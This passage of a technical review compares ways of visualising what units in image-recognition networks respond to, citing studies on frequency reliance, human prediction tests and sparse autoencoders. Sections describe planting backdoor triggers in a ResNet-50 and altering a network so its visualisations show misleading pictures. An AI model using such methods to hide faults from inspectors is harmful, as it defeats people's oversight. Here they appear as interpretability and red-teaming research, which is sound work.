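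Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested a related idea by steering networks towards particular frequencies. They started with an earlier study's networks, which had learned to imitate human brain activity and were therefore more robust to adversarial attacks. They measured which frequencies these networks relied on by analysing the perturbations that fooled them. Networks were more robust when a larger share of the perturbations' power was between 28 and 56 cycles per image, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

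Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on the human band directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases of all the waves outside that band, which keeps each wave's strength but moves its stripes. The networks came to rely more on the human band but became less robust, and the loss was greater with 50% than with 30%. Steering networks towards coarse waves improved robustness modestly at most. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning human-like features, not the main reason for the robustness.

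This is good evidence against a simple causal link, because the experiment changed the frequencies directly instead of comparing existing networks. However, it used the 2023 position of the human band. If the 2026 estimate is right, the target was about an octave too high.

### Adding noise, removing detail, or showing noise alone

A heat map shows which waves disrupt a network, not how much the network could recognise from them. Yin and colleagues also trained ImageNet networks on photographs filtered to keep only the finest detail. These networks were right more than 50% of the time, although people can hardly see anything in such images. Gavrikov and Keuper showed images containing only fine detail to networks trained on normal photographs, and even the best network was right only 9% of the time on average. The two studies used different filters, but the gap suggests that fine detail contains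 much more information than a normally trained network can use when it is given only fine detail.

Noise on a blank field can give yet another answer. In the 2026 study, Subramanian and colleagues scanned the brains of ten people while they looked at noise with and without photographs. The range of frequencies that drove a response to noise alone widened from two octaves in the first visual area of the cortex to five octaves in an area that responds to objects. But the range in which noise made it harder to identify the photograph from brain activity stayed at two octaves throughout. No one seems to have made the same comparison for the layers of a convolutional network, so the frequencies that excite a layer may not be the ones that disturb recognition.

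### Position and shape

A frequency map combines all positions, so it can show that a network fails on four-pixel stripes but not which part of an object the stripes have to cover to cause the mistake.

The amplitude of the response at each frequency also doesn't fully determine a filter's shape. The filter (1, 5, 6) rises from left to right and the filter (3, 7, 2) peaks in the middle, but they respond to a wave of any frequency with the same amplitude. Likewise, an image of a 7 and the same image rotated by 180° contain every wave at the same strength and differ only in phase.

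This loss can matter in practice. Yin and colleagues tried to protect a network against fog by training it on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to coarse waves, as intended, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. The researchers suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse structure because photographs contain so much coarse structure. Another possible reason is that the noise matched the strength of each wave in fog but not how the waves line up to form its shapes.

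## How do noise-based pictures compare with other feature visualisations?

Most people who want to see what a unit responds to either generate an image that excites it strongly or search a dataset for photographs that do. Researchers have tested both approaches much more thoroughly than noise averaging.

### Activation maximisation

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, credits activation maximisation to Erhan, Bengio and others. The procedure starts with an image x, usually random noise, and repeats one update:

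x ← x + η × (gradient of f at x)

Here f is the response of the chosen unit and η is a small step size. Only the pixels change, not the network's weights. To visualise a class, *Feature Visualization* recommends using the class score instead of the softmax probability, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the other classes' scores.

Without further restrictions, optimising an image to excite a unit usually produces a fine speckle that activates it strongly but shows nothing recognisable. This seems partly due to pooling and strided convolutions, which put a checkerboard pattern into the gradient. The pattern accumulates over thousands of updates.

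Regularisation is the general name for restrictions that prevent this. One common form subtracts two penalties from the response and maximises what is left:

f(x) − α × (sum of squared pixel values) − β × (sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels)

The penalties also change what the picture shows. For example, suppose the response is 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are neighbouring pixels limited to values between 0 and 1. Without penalties, the procedure ends at (1, 1), which makes the pixels look equally important. With α = 2 and β = 0, it ends at (0.5, 0.25), which matches the 2:1 ratio of their weights. Raising β to 2 moves the result to (0.42, 0.33). The second penalty suppresses speckle, but it also suppresses real differences between neighbours, such as edges.

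Another form of regularisation moves the image around at random, so that only patterns that survive small movements can grow. *Feature Visualization* did this in each of its 2,560 updates:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Enlarge or shrink it by up to 5%.
4. Rotate it by up to 5 degrees.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding, then compute the gradient and update the original image.

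Moving the image removes the effect of a speckle that depends on exact pixel positions but mostly preserves that of a curve or an eye. The article's method also updated the strengths of the waves that make up the image, rather than its pixel values, with scaling that made fine waves grow more slowly. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) still uses this combination of waves and random movements, with 1,000 updates.

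The strongest regularisation restricts the search to the outputs of a second network trained to generate realistic photographs. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but it can be unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

### One step or thousands

Noise averaging is equivalent to one step of activation maximisation on a blurred network, whereas activation maximisation usually takes thousands of steps. By Stein's lemma, a noise average points along the gradient of the blurred response f_σ at the starting image, which is also the direction of the first update when activation maximisation is applied to f_σ from that image.

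For a single filter followed by a ReLU, the later steps of gradient ascent add nothing, because the gradient points along the filter whenever the unit is active. In deeper layers, the gradient changes as the image changes. Once the first steps have produced faint edges, units that respond to edges become active, and later steps can arrange those edges into a corner or an eye. White noise almost never contains such an arrangement, so an average of noise images can hardly show one. But after thousands of steps, the final image may excite the unit far more than any photograph would.

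The methods also differ when a unit responds to more than one pattern. Suppose the response is max(x₁, x₂), as in a pooling step. The noise average gives both pixels equal weight, so the unit looks as if it needs both. Activation maximisation starting from (0.1, 0.2) raises only the second pixel. For the squared response (w·x)², whose noise average is blank, activation maximisation finds either w or −w, depending on the starting image. Running it from several starting images can reveal both.

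*Feature Visualization* makes several images at once and adds a term that rewards differences between them. For one channel, this produced cats, foxes and cars. The extra term can also introduce differences unrelated to the unit, including stray eyes.

### Photographs that excite the unit

The simplest alternative is to run a dataset through the network, sort the images by the unit's response, and show the top few. These images, called dataset examples, contain no optimisation artefacts, and one can also look at images that excite the unit only moderately.

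Dataset examples can correct a misleading synthetic image. In *Feature Visualization*, a single synthetic image suggested that one channel responded to the tops of dogs' heads, but more varied synthetic images pointed to fur texture. The dataset examples supported this second interpretation and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

Many things occur together in photographs, so if a channel's top images all show dogs' faces, the channel may respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. Synthetic images are supposed to separate these possibilities, because the procedure should not add a face if eyes are enough to activate the channel.

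| | Noise averaging | Activation maximisation | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | Responses | Responses and gradients | Responses and a set of images |
| **Runs for a 224×224 colour image** | About 30 million for one ReLU filter at 10% error | A few thousand, forwards and backwards | One per image in the dataset |
| **Can one set of runs serve all units?** | Yes | No | Yes |
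| **Several patterns** | Blends or cancels them | Usually shows one per run | Shows those that are in the dataset |
| **Deep layers** | Poor | Detailed, if regularised | Detailed, but the cause may be unclear |
| **Assumptions about natural images** | None with white noise | Those built into the regularisation | The choice of dataset |

The gradient requirement in the second column has exceptions. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) is about a version without gradients, and the genetic algorithm mentioned earlier also needs only responses.

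White noise doesn't favour patterns that people already expect to see, which is useful if the network has learned something strange. On ImageNet networks, though, its averages were nearly useless, so this advantage has so far been limited to small inputs.

### Do the pictures help people predict a response?

A picture that explains a unit should help people predict how the unit will respond to a new image. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this on Inception-V1, the network used in *Feature Visualization*. They started with a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a 90×90 square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the channel's average response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that produced the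 stronger response.

Each participant saw either nine reference pictures for the channel or none. The experiment involved 323 people recruited online, and the two lead researchers also did the task. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reference pictures | Online participants | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Dataset examples | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
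| Dataset examples, blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

(The paper's abstract gives 68% for the synthetic images.) The margins of error are 3 to 5 percentage points, so the online results don't show that one kind of picture helped more than another. All of them helped, but only by 6 or 7 points over no pictures. People did better than chance even without pictures, perhaps because covering the main object in a photograph often matters more than covering the background.

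This only weakly supports the claim that synthetic images isolate causes better than photographs do. The task was also about as easy as it could be, since the two squares had the most different effects possible. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people chose between two whole photographs, and dataset examples helped them more than synthetic images did.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later replaced the participants in that simpler task with a program that judges how similar two images look. Its scores for individual units correlated with people's at 0.80. They applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have units that were harder to interpret. They used dataset examples because people had done best with them.

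### Are synthetic images processed like photographs?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that activation maximisation can produce a picture unrelated to what a unit does on photographs. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 containing a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. The circuit passes on the response of, say, a feather unit when the input is a photograph, and that of a donut unit when it is synthetic. Activation maximisation then produces a picture of a donut for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs.

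Doing this to the whole last layer reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Activation maximisation starts from noise, so the classifier has to recognise noise as synthetic too, and the same circuit would therefore probably fool noise averaging.

In a second trick, which needs no classifier, Geirhos and colleagues added units that activate only when the response exceeds any seen with photographs. Synthetic images usually produce such responses. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the pictures for all 512 channels nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. Weak noise would probably not activate the extra units, so the trick might not affect noise averages.

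Both tricks require tampering with the network, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception-V1. They made a synthetic image for each class and compared the responses it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

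The similarity was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and increased only in the last third. In those earlier layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were no closer to those for a real cat than the activations for a photograph of a pizza would be. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat has different fine detail from a photograph. But the middle layers are supposed to respond to object parts, which a good picture of a cat should have in common with a photograph of one.

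This criticism also applies to noise averaging, because white noise resembles photographs even less than the synthetic images do. The test would still be worth running on noise averages of MNIST digits, where the difference may be smaller.

### What the highest point leaves out

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when activation maximisation can be reliable in principle. Suppose the procedure works perfectly and gives the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with those responses. They prove that someone who knows only this, and that the unit belongs to a neural network, can't predict the response to other images, even roughly. Also knowing that the response is convex, or that it always rises with every pixel, doesn't help.

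The guarantee fails even for linear responses. Suppose two units respond to two pixels, each between 0 and 1, with (2x₁ + x₂)/3 and (x₁ + 2x₂)/3. Both responses have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so the picture is the same for both units. But for the image (1, 0), the first response is 0.67, closer to the maximum, and the second is 0.33, closer to the minimum.

Among the cases studied, a full guarantee holds only for a constant response or a linear response to a single number. If the response is known to change slowly enough everywhere, one can at least tell whether it is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

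Noise averaging distinguishes the two linear units because their averages are in the ratios 2:1 and 1:2. It measures slopes instead of a highest point, so this proof doesn't apply to it. It has a similar limit, though, because different deep units can have the same noise average. Penalties such as α can also make activation maximisation recover a linear unit's slopes, as in the earlier example, but then the final image is no longer the true maximum.

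### Finding a planted trigger

A more practical test is whether a picture helps someone find a fault in a network. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so they knew which faults there were to find. Four of the triggers were patches, such as a smiley face that makes the network label an image "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as a jellybean texture across the whole image. Four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network label the image "cicada" in 30.8% of cases.

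The first test applied 16 attribution methods to images that already contained a patch. A good attribution map should highlight the patch, but most methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector. This test was easier than real use, because someone looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have images containing the patch.

They then tested nine methods that generate or assemble pictures without access to triggered images. For each method, 100 people used the pictures to try to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method reached an average of 50% correct. The best were adversarial methods, which look for patches that change the network's output. None of the nine helped people find the style triggers.

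The version of activation maximisation that updates waves did not convincingly succeed, but a version that generates the image with a small auxiliary network was among the best methods when applied to the class score. Pictures of internal units that contribute strongly to the class were less helpful than pictures of the class itself, perhaps because several units together represent the trigger and each also responds to irrelevant things.

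Noise averaging wasn't among the nine methods in Casper and colleagues' benchmark. It would probably have done badly, because the patches it found on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had a fixed position, while the benchmark's patches were placed at random positions in ImageNet photographs. The benchmark may still be easier than real debugging, since networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly.

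### Taking a small network apart

In a separate challenge, Casper published a small convolutional network that sorts MNIST digits into two classes by a secret rule, with 95.58% accuracy. He gave a picture of a 1 as a hint. The team that solved the challenge in 2023 used activation maximisation, but mostly as a source of ideas.

Principal component analysis reduced the responses of the 200 units in the last hidden layer to two numbers per MNIST image, and the resulting points formed a V. One class lay at the corner and the other along both arms, so there seemed to be two separate ways to belong to the second class.

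Activation maximisation of the output gave no clear picture, but pictures of the individual units showed either a 1 or a 1 with dark and light swapped. This suggested subtracting mid-grey from the picture of the 1, multiplying the result by the input pixel by pixel, and adding up the products. Under this rule, an image belongs to the second class if the total is very high or very low. The rule agreed with the network's answers for 96.2% of the images.

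The team then tested the explanation by changing the units' responses. They identified 48 units that respond to a 1, 31 that respond to an inverted 1, and 121 that do nothing useful. Setting units to zero gave misleading results because zero wasn't the normal resting level of the inverted-1 group. So they replaced each unit's response with its lowest response to any MNIST image.

For images resembling an inverted 1, doing this to the inverted-1 group reduced agreement with the network's original answers to chance, while doing it to the other group had little effect. The reverse held for images resembling a 1. In a stricter test, the team replaced every unit's response with its response to another image that, according to their explanation, should have the same effect. This left 93 to 94% of the answers unchanged.

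Averaging noise images according to the network's answers could easily have missed this rule. The average is blank when the starting image is midway between the two limits, as with the squared response, and would show only one of the two patterns when the starting image is near one limit. Spike-triggered covariance should find the pattern in either case, but not the two groups of units that compute it.

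### Noise in automatic descriptions

Some tools describe a channel in words instead of pictures. Network Dissection compares the image regions where the channel responds strongly with labelled regions, and assigns the label whose regions overlap most. MILAN gives the dataset examples that activate the channel most strongly to a captioning network, which writes a description such as "plants".

In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added Gaussian noise to these images and ran both tools again. The table shows how many channel descriptions changed in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16, which was trained to recognise places.

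| Noise level σ | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

Even at σ = 0.05, the images look unchanged to a person. Earlier layers were more stable, and at σ = 0.02 none of the Network Dissection labels in the third block of layers changed. Carefully chosen disturbances were far more effective than random noise. Srivastava and colleagues changed more than 80% of the labels in the higher layers by altering fewer than 10% of the images.

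The MILAN figures may overstate how sensitive the channels themselves are to noise. The captioning network also receives the noisy images, so its own sensitivity may account for part of the change. Srivastava and colleagues also used an automatic measure of similarity to decide whether two descriptions differed, and their cutoff produces some errors in both directions, so some of the changed descriptions may be paraphrases.

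A simple precaution follows for anyone using these tools: add a little noise to the images, repeat the description, and distrust those that change.

### Visualising features in 2025 and 2026

The channel that responded to cats, foxes and cars suggests that a single unit isn't always the right thing to visualise. Much recent work instead uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's responses as a longer list of features. Most of these features are zero for any given input, and researchers hope that each one has a single meaning.

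The sparse autoencoder in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, turns the 768 numbers describing one patch of an image into 8,192 features z, then rebuilds the 768 numbers from them. Training minimises

(mean squared error of the rebuilt numbers) + λ × (average of |z|)

where the second term keeps most features near zero.

Each feature still needs a description, and researchers use the older visualisation methods to find one. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to the features, penalising large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and randomly transforming the image. More often, researchers look at the image patches where a feature is strongest.

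Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, warn that the patch where a feature is strong in a vision transformer may not be the patch that caused it, because these networks mix information from the whole image. They used attribution to find the causes. One feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth also needed the eyes and nose. When they inserted patches into an image, those chosen by attribution controlled the feature better than those where it was strongest.

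Researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether such features are understandable. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model guess a feature's meaning from captions of image patches and the feature's strength in each patch. A language model then used the guess to predict the feature's strength in other images. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. It did not correlate with the usual measures, such as how sparse the features are, nor did those measures correlate with one another.

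One could apply noise averaging to these features too, since each is a number computed from the image. But a sparse feature is zero for most inputs, so most noise patterns would contribute nothing to its average. The autoencoder also learned from responses to photographs, so its features' responses to white noise may have little to do with their usual meaning.

No published study seems to compare noise averages directly with activation maximisation or dataset examples on the same units. Borji and Lin judged the resemblance to other visualisations by eye. A fair comparison could reuse the covered-square task on a small network, adding noise averages to the reference pictures. It should include channels from several layers. Noise averaging recovers first-layer filters exactly, so testing only that layer would overstate how well the method works.
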